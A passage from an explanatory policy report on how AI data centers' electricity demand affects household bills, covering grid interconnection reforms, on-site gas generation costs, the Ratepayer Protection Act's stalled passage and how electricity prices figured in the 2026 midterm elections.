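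The major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new data centers and power plants in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five sets of sweeping changes. Interested parties have until December 15 to respond, according to RMI, an energy research group. More than a year after Wright's directive, FERC has not yet ruled on the main changes that the directive led to.

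### On-site generation in practice

A company that wants its own large gas plant faces about the same wait as a utility. In July 2025, experts already expected a new gas plant to take at least five years because of supply chain backlogs, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. A developer who started planning one after Trump's first Davos speech would probably get it around 2030. Companies that need power sooner use smaller turbines and engines, which arrive faster but generally burn more gas per kilowatt-hour.

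The cost depends heavily on backup. Suppose a data center uses 100 MW around the clock, or 876 million kWh a year, and gets it from four 25 MW generators with no backup. The generators cost $250 million in total. If the owner needs to recover 13% of that each year, they cost 3.7 cents per kWh. Fuel and upkeep add 4 cents, bringing the total to 7.7 cents, slightly less than the 8 cents that industrial customers paid on average in 2023.

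But generators need repairs, and sometimes one fails while another is already out of service. To keep running when that happens, the company needs six generators instead of four, and its power costs 9.6 cents. Batteries can cover short gaps. A grid connection can replace the spare generators, but then the grid has to hold capacity in reserve for a customer that rarely uses it.

In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's planning left out some of the demand from sites with their own generators and ordered PJM to fix this, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. If PJM counts a 500 MW data center with its own 500 MW plant as needing nothing from the grid, nobody buys capacity for it. If that plant then fails during a heat wave, the grid must suddenly supply 500 MW unless the data center shuts down.

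The extra cost of spare generators, about $16 million a year in the example, matters less to a technology company than it would to a factory. If the data center and its computers cost $4 billion, a one-year wait for power after they are finished would cost $200 million in interest at 5%. This is why Trump could plausibly tell the executives that their choice "was not about cost".

On-site plants can also help the grid. Representative Darrell Issa of California said at the signing that data centers near Reno, Nevada, had built large backup plants and had needed to run them extensively only when California asked for help avoiding blackouts.

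Gas turbines expose people who live nearby to pollution, including nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 gas turbines at xAI's first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and accused the company of running them without the required air permits. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt, and the county later issued a permit for 15. The turbines got the data center running quickly, as Trump wanted, but residents had little chance to object before the turbines were in use. Issa said at the March event that the new plants would be "clean burning" and would not run on diesel. Gas is cleaner than diesel or coal, but a gas plant that runs all day can still emit more than a diesel generator that runs a few hours a year.

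The clearest example of a large data center with its own power supply is still Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas. At the March signing, xAI said the batteries at its site on the Tennessee-Mississippi border would hold enough backup power for Memphis. Google was about to buy Intersect Power, a developer whose purchase would let it build data centers beside new power plants. In Pennsylvania in July 2025, companies announced more than $90 billion of AI and energy projects, including $25 billion from the investment firm Blackstone for data centers and gas plants, according to the White House's *President Trump Solidifies U.S. Position as Leader in AI* (2025). Announced plants cannot produce power until their developers obtain turbines.

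### How much electricity AI needs

Trump bases his case for on-site plants on how much energy he says AI needs. In January 2025 he said the country needed to double its energy for AI. In March 2026 he said people had told him that AI alone would need triple the country's present energy, or perhaps double. On July 8, 2026, he said the industry needed "more energy than the entire country produces right now", and that some people put it at almost double.

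No published projection comes close to the July claim, which Jacobson (2026) rated "Mostly False" in *Data centers need a lot of energy*, a fact-check for PolitiFact. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in June 2026 that data centers would use 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity in 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, put the 2030 share at 9% to 17%, up from 4% to 5% today. The EIA's highest figure for 2050 was 15%. The largest estimate Jacobson found, from Boston Consulting Group, was about a quarter of the electricity the country generated in 2023.

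Suppose the country uses 100 units of electricity today, 5 of them in data centers, and all other use stays the same. If data centers reach 17% of the total, they will use about 19 units out of about 114. To use as much as the whole country does now, they would have to reach 51% of the total, or 100 units out of 195. To use twice that much, they would have to reach 68%.

These projections could be too low. AI has advanced faster than many people expected, and the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) describes its long-term scenarios as alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". But the projections would have to be too low by a factor of four or more for Trump to be right. The exaggeration also helps his argument, because if AI needed more power than the entire country produces, no utility could supply it and on-site plants would be the only option. An increase of 14% is large,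 especially if concentrated in a few regions and within five years, but utilities could meet much of it if they had enough time.

### Where the two aims conflict

Protecting households conflicts with building quickly mainly because data centers can connect before their new supply is ready. They then compete for existing power, which in PJM raises the capacity price for everyone. PJM proposed cutting power during shortages to large users that had not brought matching new generation. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC may be right about the law, but its decision removed the closest thing the region had to an enforceable version of Trump's demand.

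The administration's answer is for data centers to use power flexibly. Those that can cut their use when power is short could connect sooner and require less new capacity, and the companies have pledged to share their backup power in shortages. Google says it already moves computing work elsewhere during extreme weather. Flexibility could solve much of the problem, since the grid is short of power for only a few hours a year. But only a handful of grid operators have seriously adopted arrangements that reward it, according to *Large Load Reform*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research center.

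The administration's hostility to wind power is harder to reconcile with either aim. On March 4, Trump called wind "worthless" and told the executives "you don't get approvals for wind". He also questioned whether China had any wind farms, though it has more wind power than any other country. Developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts (GW) of capacity to the US grid in 2026, the EIA reported four days before the State of the Union address:

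| Source | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 51% |
| Batteries | 24 | 28% |
| Wind | 11.8 | 14% |
| Natural gas | 6.3 | 7% |

These figures cover plants on the grid, so they may miss gas plants that serve only a data center. They also overstate the contribution of solar and wind, which produce well below their full capacity on average. Even so, if wind farms average 35% of their capacity and gas plants 60%, the new wind farms will produce slightly more electricity over a year than the new gas plants.

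The White House replies that wind and solar are unreliable and that earlier governments subsidized them too heavily. Reliability is a good reason to want gas and nuclear plants as well, because a data center needs power on still nights and most batteries last only a few hours. But wind farms save fuel whenever the wind blows, so their unreliability is a poor reason to block them while demand is climbing. Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, told E&E News that the administration talked about abundance but was "creating scarcity". The administration had also withdrawn support from one of the country's largest planned transmission projects, which would carry renewable power from the Great Plains to eastern cities.

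Old coal plants add to supply, but someone has to cover their losses. Suppose a 1,000 MW plant runs half the time and loses $10 on every megawatt-hour. Keeping it open costs about $44 million a year, or $44 each for a million customers. The White House says in its fact sheet that Trump saved 74 coal plants from rules that would have closed them, and that another order kept 17,000 MW of plants online, reducing costs and making the grid more reliable.

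This defense is strongest in PJM, which cannot buy as much capacity as it needs, so a coal plant there could be worth more than the money it loses. Where the grid has spare capacity, as regulators found for Michigan's Campbell plant, households may be paying for protection they do not need. A count of plants saved does not distinguish those the grid needs from those it does not.

Most of the planned on-site plants would burn gas, which also produces about 40% of the country's electricity. A company that builds its own gas plant competes with households for fuel instead of electricity. A 1 GW plant running continuously burns roughly 0.16 billion cubic feet a day, so 20 of them would use about 3% of American production. If the price of gas rose by $1 per million British thermal units, gas-fired electricity would cost about 0.7 cents more per kWh. A household that uses 900 kWh a month and gets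 40% of its electricity from gas would pay about $2.50 more a month, and possibly over $6 more in markets where gas plants set the price of all electricity. Households that heat with gas would also pay more for heating.

The administration is relying on more drilling to keep gas cheap, and so far the evidence supports this approach. Production grew enough in 2026 to keep prices low despite the war and higher exports. But most of the large gas plants for data centers have not been built yet, so their effect on gas prices is still to come.

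### Why local opposition threatened construction

Most data centers would still need local zoning approval even if Congress and FERC did everything the administration wanted. The Action Plan's offer of federal land lets only some of them avoid this requirement. A county board can reject a project even when the developer has turbines, fuel and federal permits, and it may then have to find another site and start again with a new utility.

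That risk was growing by early 2026, as public opposition rose and communities rejected some projects. Delay is especially damaging to companies that believe they are in a race. Dina Powell McCormick of Meta told Trump that the next three years were "the whole game". A promise to protect household bills could therefore help companies build data centers even if it never lowered a bill, as long as local officials believed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point, saying that communities do not simply give their trust and that the pledge was "a huge part" of building it.

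Trump has also suggested that China is spending heavily to promote opposition to data centers, in remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Trump*. Residents have enough reasons of their own to object, and a gas plant next to the data center can add to them, though foreign money might amplify their complaints.

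## The 2026 midterm campaign

Electricity prices remained a political issue after Trump's announcement. The share of Americans who called their utilities unaffordable rose from 45% in February 2026 to 57% in October, according to a poll in ABC News' *Ahead of midterms, backlash grows over soaring electricity bills* (2026). On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. It is much harder to tell how many votes for Congress depended on electricity bills, because gasoline prices had risen much faster over the same period.

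### What candidates promised

Voters chose governors in 36 states and utility commissioners in nine. Many candidates for state office wanted to crack down on utilities, Reuters reported, and some proposed freezing rates or cutting the profits that commissions allow. They had a model in the winning 2025 campaigns in New Jersey and Virginia.

Utilities were easy to attack because they were seeking large rate increases. *Fuel prices dominate midterm election discussions* (Blum, 2026) reports that they requested $23.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which put them on course to match the 2025 record of nearly $31 billion. If commissions approve the usual 64% of the nine-month total, customers will pay about $15 billion.

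In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, who was running for reelection, demanded that the utility PECO withdraw a request for higher rates. In April he announced that PECO had agreed, and said this would reduce future bills by as much as $34 a month. The withdrawal spared customers an increase but did not lower their current bills, and PECO can ask again later.

Political pressure of this kind can raise utilities' borrowing costs. In June, the credit rating agency Fitch lowered its outlook for North American utilities to "deteriorating", citing political efforts to limit bills and profits. If lenders charge a utility half a percentage point more on $5 billion of new debt, it owes another $25 million a year in interest, which its commission will normally let it collect from customers. For a utility with a million customers, that is about $2 a month each, much less than the increase Shapiro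 stopped, but customers would pay it for as long as the debt lasts.

In Ohio, where residential bills had risen by more than 20% in two years, the candidates for governor proposed different remedies. Amy Acton, the Democrat, supported a moratorium on data centers and promised to appoint commissioners who were "not beholden to utility companies". Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, said that Ohioans living near data centers would not pay electricity bills.

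Ramaswamy's offer would cost a data center little if "near" meant only the closest households. For a 500 MW data center, paying the bills of 5,000 households at $163 a month each would cost about $9.8 million a year, or 0.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center uses. That might well win over the neighbors. But Ohio is on PJM's grid, where a data center can also raise the capacity price for households hundreds of miles away, which would get nothing from the offer.

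Acton's moratorium has a similar limit. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) points out that blocked projects may move to more welcoming places. Stopping a data center in Ohio does not help Ohioans much with the capacity price if the developer builds it in Pennsylvania instead. A moratorium can still give a state time to negotiate better terms before the next data center arrives. Construction unions mostly dislike the idea because data centers bring them jobs.

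Governors of both parties had already imposed temporary restrictions. Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, froze permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, halted new grid connections pending an audit. Abbott also signed the pledge, so he evidently did not think the pledge was enough by itself.

Trump was less sympathetic to opponents of data centers than many Republican candidates were. He wrote on social media that communities opposed to the centers must want to end up "backwards and poor", according to ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026). That same week, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was defending his seat, told the Senate that Americans were "understandably concerned" about their bills.

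### Bills in the battleground districts

Republicans defending close House seats faced voters whose electricity bills had risen quickly. In the median competitive Republican-held district, September bills were 21% higher in 2026 than in 2024, according to Heatmap's *The Battleground Districts Where Electricity Bills Have Surged the Most* (2026).

The figures come from Heatmap and MIT's *Electricity Price Hub*, a public database built with the Clean Economy Project. Such comparisons used to be difficult because price data were scattered across many sources, according to Resources' *Mapping Electricity Prices across the Country*. The project's researchers estimate each utility's residential rates and bills every month. For a congressional district, they average the bills of the utilities in their data, weighted by electricity sales.

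Suppose one utility accounts for 80% of a district's residential sales and has an average bill of $150, while another accounts for 20% and has an average bill of $100. The district's average is $140. If the larger utility's average bill rises to $180, the district's average rises 17%, to $164, even though the smaller utility's customers pay the same as before.

Comparing one September with another avoids most seasonal distortion, but the bills are not adjusted for inflation, so part of the 21% increase reflects the general rise in prices. In the mid-Atlantic states, the comparison also includes the full jump in PJM's capacity price, because the much higher price reached customers nine months after September 2024.

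In New Jersey's 7th District, where Republican Tom Kean Jr. faced Democrat Rebecca Bennett, the average September bill was about $40, or 35%, higher than two years earlier, which implies a rise from roughly $114 to $154. Over the latest 12 months, residents paid about $300 more than in the previous 12. But the district is the 15th wealthiest in the country, and about a third of its households earn more than $200,000 a year. If higher bills moved votes there, it was probably more because they annoyed people than because they caused hardship.

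Heatmap's analysis shows where a campaign about electricity bills might have worked, but a district's average bill is not evidence that bills changed anyone's vote. The same is true of ABC News' finding that five of the ten states with the largest increases in electricity costs had competitive Senate races. Those five included Maine, where costs had risen 16% in a year, and Ohio, where they had risen 12%.

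### Polls after the announcement

The 12-point rise in people calling their utilities unaffordable is probably too large to be due to chance. The question covered utilities in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of natural gas or water. There is also no way to tell from the poll what opinion would have been if Trump had not announced the pledge.

Data centers were unpopular throughout the year. In a Gallup poll in March, 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area, and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 people in late August, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, including 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure in August is weak evidence that opposition had softened.

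In a September poll by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, nearly two-thirds of respondents were also extremely or very concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices, and 57% were that concerned about water supplies. Charles Hua, who runs PowerLines, told Blum that whether data centers raise rates in a particular state is "a very nuanced conversation", but he thought people in most states now believed they could.

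None of these questions covered whether people had heard of the pledge or believed the companies would keep it, so the polls cannot measure how many people it reassured. But they show that most Americans were still worried about higher prices months after seven companies promised to protect consumers from them.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress came closest to writing the pledge into law with the Ratepayer Protection Act, a separate bill sponsored by Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida. Both were among their parties' most vulnerable members, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52-0 in June, and the House passed it 417-3 on September 16. Democrats Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois cast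 the three votes against it.

The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after the energy crises of the 1970s. That law pushes states to consider ways of reducing energy costs. The bill would require state utility commissions to consider a standard for charging data centers the full cost of the new power and transmission upgrades needed to serve them. Commissions would have to start within one year of enactment and finish within two.

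A commission would not have to adopt the standard. If the bill had become law in September 2026, a commission could have opened its proceeding in September 2027 and decided a year later to make no changes.

The committee also narrowed the definition of a large user. The original bill defined large users by peak electricity demand, so it would have included some factories. The amended version covers facilities that use electricity mainly for storing data and computing. The American Iron and Steel Institute and other industry groups then dropped their objections. A steel mill that needs a new power line can shift costs to households in the same way as a data center, so the change probably had more to do with politics than with how grid costs work.

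| | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Ratepayer Protection Act | Democrats' GRID Savings Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to act | Companies that signed | State utility commissions | Large data centers |
| What they would have to do | Supply power and pay for upgrades | Consider a standard for charging data centers | Pay the full cost of grid upgrades |
| Can they refuse? | Yes, they can withdraw | Yes, they can reject the standard | No |
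| Status | Signed in March | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate | Proposed |

Unlike the pledge, the Ratepayer Protection Act would create a legal duty, but for regulators rather than companies. The act also leaves out the pledge's promises about local jobs and backup power. Neither directly stops a data center's demand from raising the price paid to existing power plants in PJM's capacity auction.

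House Speaker Mike Johnson made the bill sound much stronger than it was when he said it "guarantees" that American families "won't foot the bill" for AI infrastructure (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026). The bill cannot guarantee that, because it lets every commission say no. Other supporters more accurately called it a "modest first start". Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, had dismissed the pledge as toothless in February, but he voted for the bill and promised that it was only the beginning.

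The bill's practical effect would probably be small. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" a shift to large-load tariffs that was already under way (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, thought the bill was useful for showing that both parties supported what states were doing, but she expected limited direct change. It might matter most in states that have not yet examined the question, because their commissions would at least have to hold a proceeding in which consumer advocates could argue for the standard.

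Cornell researchers cited by Gioino estimated that data center operators were paying only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. If that estimate is roughly right, existing state rules have let operators pay far less than those costs, and a requirement only to consider closing the gap looks weak.

### Why the Senate blocked it

Husted, who had introduced his own version of the bill, asked the Senate on September 17 to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected. He wanted the Senate to pass his own bill, which would require large users to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected to that, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

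Husted's argument in that debate was close to the administration's. He said that if people thought every new data center would raise their bills, communities would reject the centers, construction would slow and China would gain ground.

On September 30, senators voted 57-43 to take up the bill, three votes short of the 60 it needed. All 53 Republicans voted for it, along with Democrats Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Ossoff and Warnock represent Georgia, where voters had voted out two utility commissioners a year earlier.

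Majority Leader John Thune said Democrats wanted to deny Republicans a win before the election. Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centers pay "by law, not by suggestion", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Both parties could fairly be accused of electioneering. Republicans held the vote at the request of Husted, who was trailing in his race, according to *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Senate Democrats blocked a bill that all but three of the House Democrats who voted had supported.

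Democrats also had a reason beyond the campaign to oppose the bill. Once Congress has passed a weak bill called the Ratepayer Protection Act, its members have less reason to return to the subject, and supporters of a mandate lose the pressure that might get it passed. But the bill would have taken nothing away from households, and it could have reached the president's desk immediately, as Husted said. At best, it would have prevented some future increases in electricity prices, not lowered them as he claimed.

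The vote left the bill stalled. It will expire and have to be reintroduced unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The results on November 3

Democrats will control the House and Senate from January. The results for the Ratepayer Protection Act's main supporters do not suggest that sponsoring it helped much. Evans lost to Democrat Manny Rutinel, according to Scripps News' *Democrat Manny Rutinel flips competitive Colorado 8th District* (2026). Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, a former senator who had called him "the face of data centers". Castor beat Republican Mike Beltran, according to Paul's *Hillsborough County election results* (2026), even though Florida's legislature had redrawn her district to favor Republicans. She said she had won despite the efforts of "tech bros and polluters", according to WJNO's *Tampa Democrat Kathy Castor Returns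 To Congress Despite Redistricting* (2026).

Of the two Republicans and one Democrat who had championed nearly the same bill, only the Democrat kept her seat. A national swing toward Democrats explains that result better than the bill does. Brown's victory is still notable because Trump had carried Ohio by more than 11 points in 2024 and Brown had made data centers central to his attack.

In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising a data center freeze. Fortune reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed the pledge, spent at least $225 million in the state. In Arizona, Democrats gained control of the governorship and both legislative chambers at once for the first time in 60 years. *Energy and Water Issues Propel Democrats to Victory in Arizona* (Myskow, 2026) attributed much of that victory to energy and water issues.

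Democrats won two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission in 2026. Peter Hubbard, one of the Democrats elected in 2025, had to run again and beat Fitz Johnson, the Republican he had unseated then. Shelia Edwards won a seat that a Republican was giving up. Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January, their first majority in more than 20 years, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026).

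Republicans had blamed their 2025 defeat in Georgia on an odd-year election in which Atlanta's local contests brought out Democrats. That explanation does not apply to the 2026 midterm, when the whole state voted for Congress, but the national swing that year helped Democrats running for almost any office. The two elections together are stronger evidence that electricity bills mattered than either is alone, but they still cannot separate the effect of bills from that of anger at Trump.

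The new commissioners will inherit a dispute about a data center that OpenAI plans in Savannah. *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026) reports that it would need about 3,200 MW and that Georgia Power says the deal will cut a typical customer's bill by $15 a month. A saving of that size is possible in principle. For a million households, it would cost $180 million a year. A data center that used 3,200 MW around the clock would buy about 28 billion kWh a year, so it could cover that amount by paying 0.64 cents per kWh above the cost of serving it.

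Nobody outside the deal can check whether it will pay that much. The utility declined to explain the terms, and the published contract was entirely redacted, according to Grist's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). This secrecy is unlikely to persuade people who already think data centers get special treatment.

Democrats won two seats on the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, which had been all Republican (Priest, 2026, *Democrats break up all-Republican majority on Corporation Commission*). Republicans still hold three of the five seats, so Democrats will need at least one Republican vote to block a rate increase. Utility commission races across the country attracted millions of dollars in outside spending, and Democrats won some of them in Republican states, according to Krugman (2026), *Blue Wave Trickled Down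 to Little-Known Utility Commissions*.

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, most of them aimed at restricting construction. Voters sided against the industry in 40. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

These votes are the clearest evidence from the election because they were only about data centers. When the companies signed the pledge in March, Trump predicted that communities that had been rejecting data centers would now accept them. These votes come closest to testing that prediction, and it did not hold in these places.

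The 41 places were not typical, though, because measures usually get on the ballot where opponents are already organized. A county that quietly approves a data center never holds a vote on it. Opponents also complained about water and air pollution, so some would have voted the same way even if the companies had paid for all the power lines and plants.

### Whether it was an energy election

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that campaigns mostly for Democrats, argues in *The Energy Election* (2026) that voters punished Republicans for higher energy costs and chose candidates who supported clean energy. It cites a late poll of battleground voters in which two of the top three issues related to energy costs.

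Some of its other evidence is weaker. It says utility bills have risen by "as much as 18%" since Trump took office, but the seasonal difference between January and April inflates that figure. To show that energy policy turned Trump voters into Democrats, it cites a report about people switching parties over gasoline. Trump's pledge concerned only electricity, and combining the two makes it impossible to tell which one voters cared about.

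Gasoline was a more prominent issue than electricity. Blum wrote in October that record fuel prices "dominated the discourse" before the election. Regular gasoline then averaged $4.33 a gallon, 42% more than a year earlier, while electricity prices had risen about 5%. Blum still thought utility bills could tip some close races, and Hua could not think of an earlier election in which they had been a campaign issue in this way.

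The AI policy newsletter Transformer was more skeptical in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), which found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That finding is about AI, not electricity in general, so it does not completely contradict the League. Someone who voted against a Republican because of a high power bill, without thinking about data centers, would fit both accounts.

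Exit polls can show how many voters were worried about electricity costs and whom those voters supported, but not how they would have voted if their bills had stayed the same.

Suppose an exit poll finds that 30% of voters call energy costs their most important issue, and that 70% of that group voted Democratic. The issue added 1.5 percentage points to the party's total share if 65% of the group would have voted Democratic anyway, but 6 points, enough to decide many races, if only 50% would have. The exit poll can't distinguish between these cases because the result is 70% in both.

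Exit polls also leave out nonvoters, who may include angry Republicans. And voters worried about their electricity bills do not always choose the candidate who talks most about the issue. In New Jersey in 2025, the Democrat who promised a rate freeze did worst among voters who called electricity costs a major problem.

A better test would compare districts where bills rose by 35% with similar districts where they rose by 5%. If bills changed many votes, the first group should have moved further toward Democrats. Researchers could use Heatmap's data to make that comparison for House races, though they would need to account for differences in income, party loyalty and gasoline prices.

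The evidence so far suggests that electricity bills helped Democrats but were not the main reason they won Congress. The case for a larger effect is strongest in Georgia's commission races. Opposition to data centers clearly decided the local measures, but electricity bills were only one of the reasons for that opposition.

### Proposals since the vote

Democrats have not agreed on what to do with their victory. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on "advanced AI development", which goes well beyond electricity. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI companies' chief executives to testify under oath, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised many subpoenas. Investigations are the easiest thing for the new majority to deliver while Trump can veto legislation. Gioino objects that voters asked for lower bills,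 not viral clips.

Hearings could be useful if members of Congress used them to obtain facts the pledge does not require companies to disclose, such as what they have paid utilities and how many new power plants they have financed. A committee could also ask about contracts like the one in Savannah.

In *Powering the Midterms* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, recommends that governors combine immediate relief and closer supervision of utilities with investment in clean energy and efficiency. Governors can offer relief and tighten supervision quickly, as Shapiro and Sherrill found, but the investment would take years to affect bills. Georgia's Democratic commissioners have promised much the same combination, but the three-year freeze on base rates that the commission approved in 2025 limits how much they can change right away.

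Republicans' main national proposals are still the pledge and the Ratepayer Protection Act. The act's lead Republican sponsors will both be out of Congress in January. Some Republicans have distanced themselves from Trump's enthusiasm for AI, which could make a compromise easier. Hasan Nazar of the energy finance company Crux told DiGangi that energy crises tend to create openings for new policy (*Energy affordability tops voter concerns in election set to shake up Congress*, 2026).

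Democrats could reintroduce the GRID Savings Act, but it would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Its supporters would also have to decide how far to override the states. Congress left retail rates to state commissions in 1935 and can change that, but a federal rule on who pays for the grid would take some authority away from state regulators, including the new Democratic majority in Georgia.
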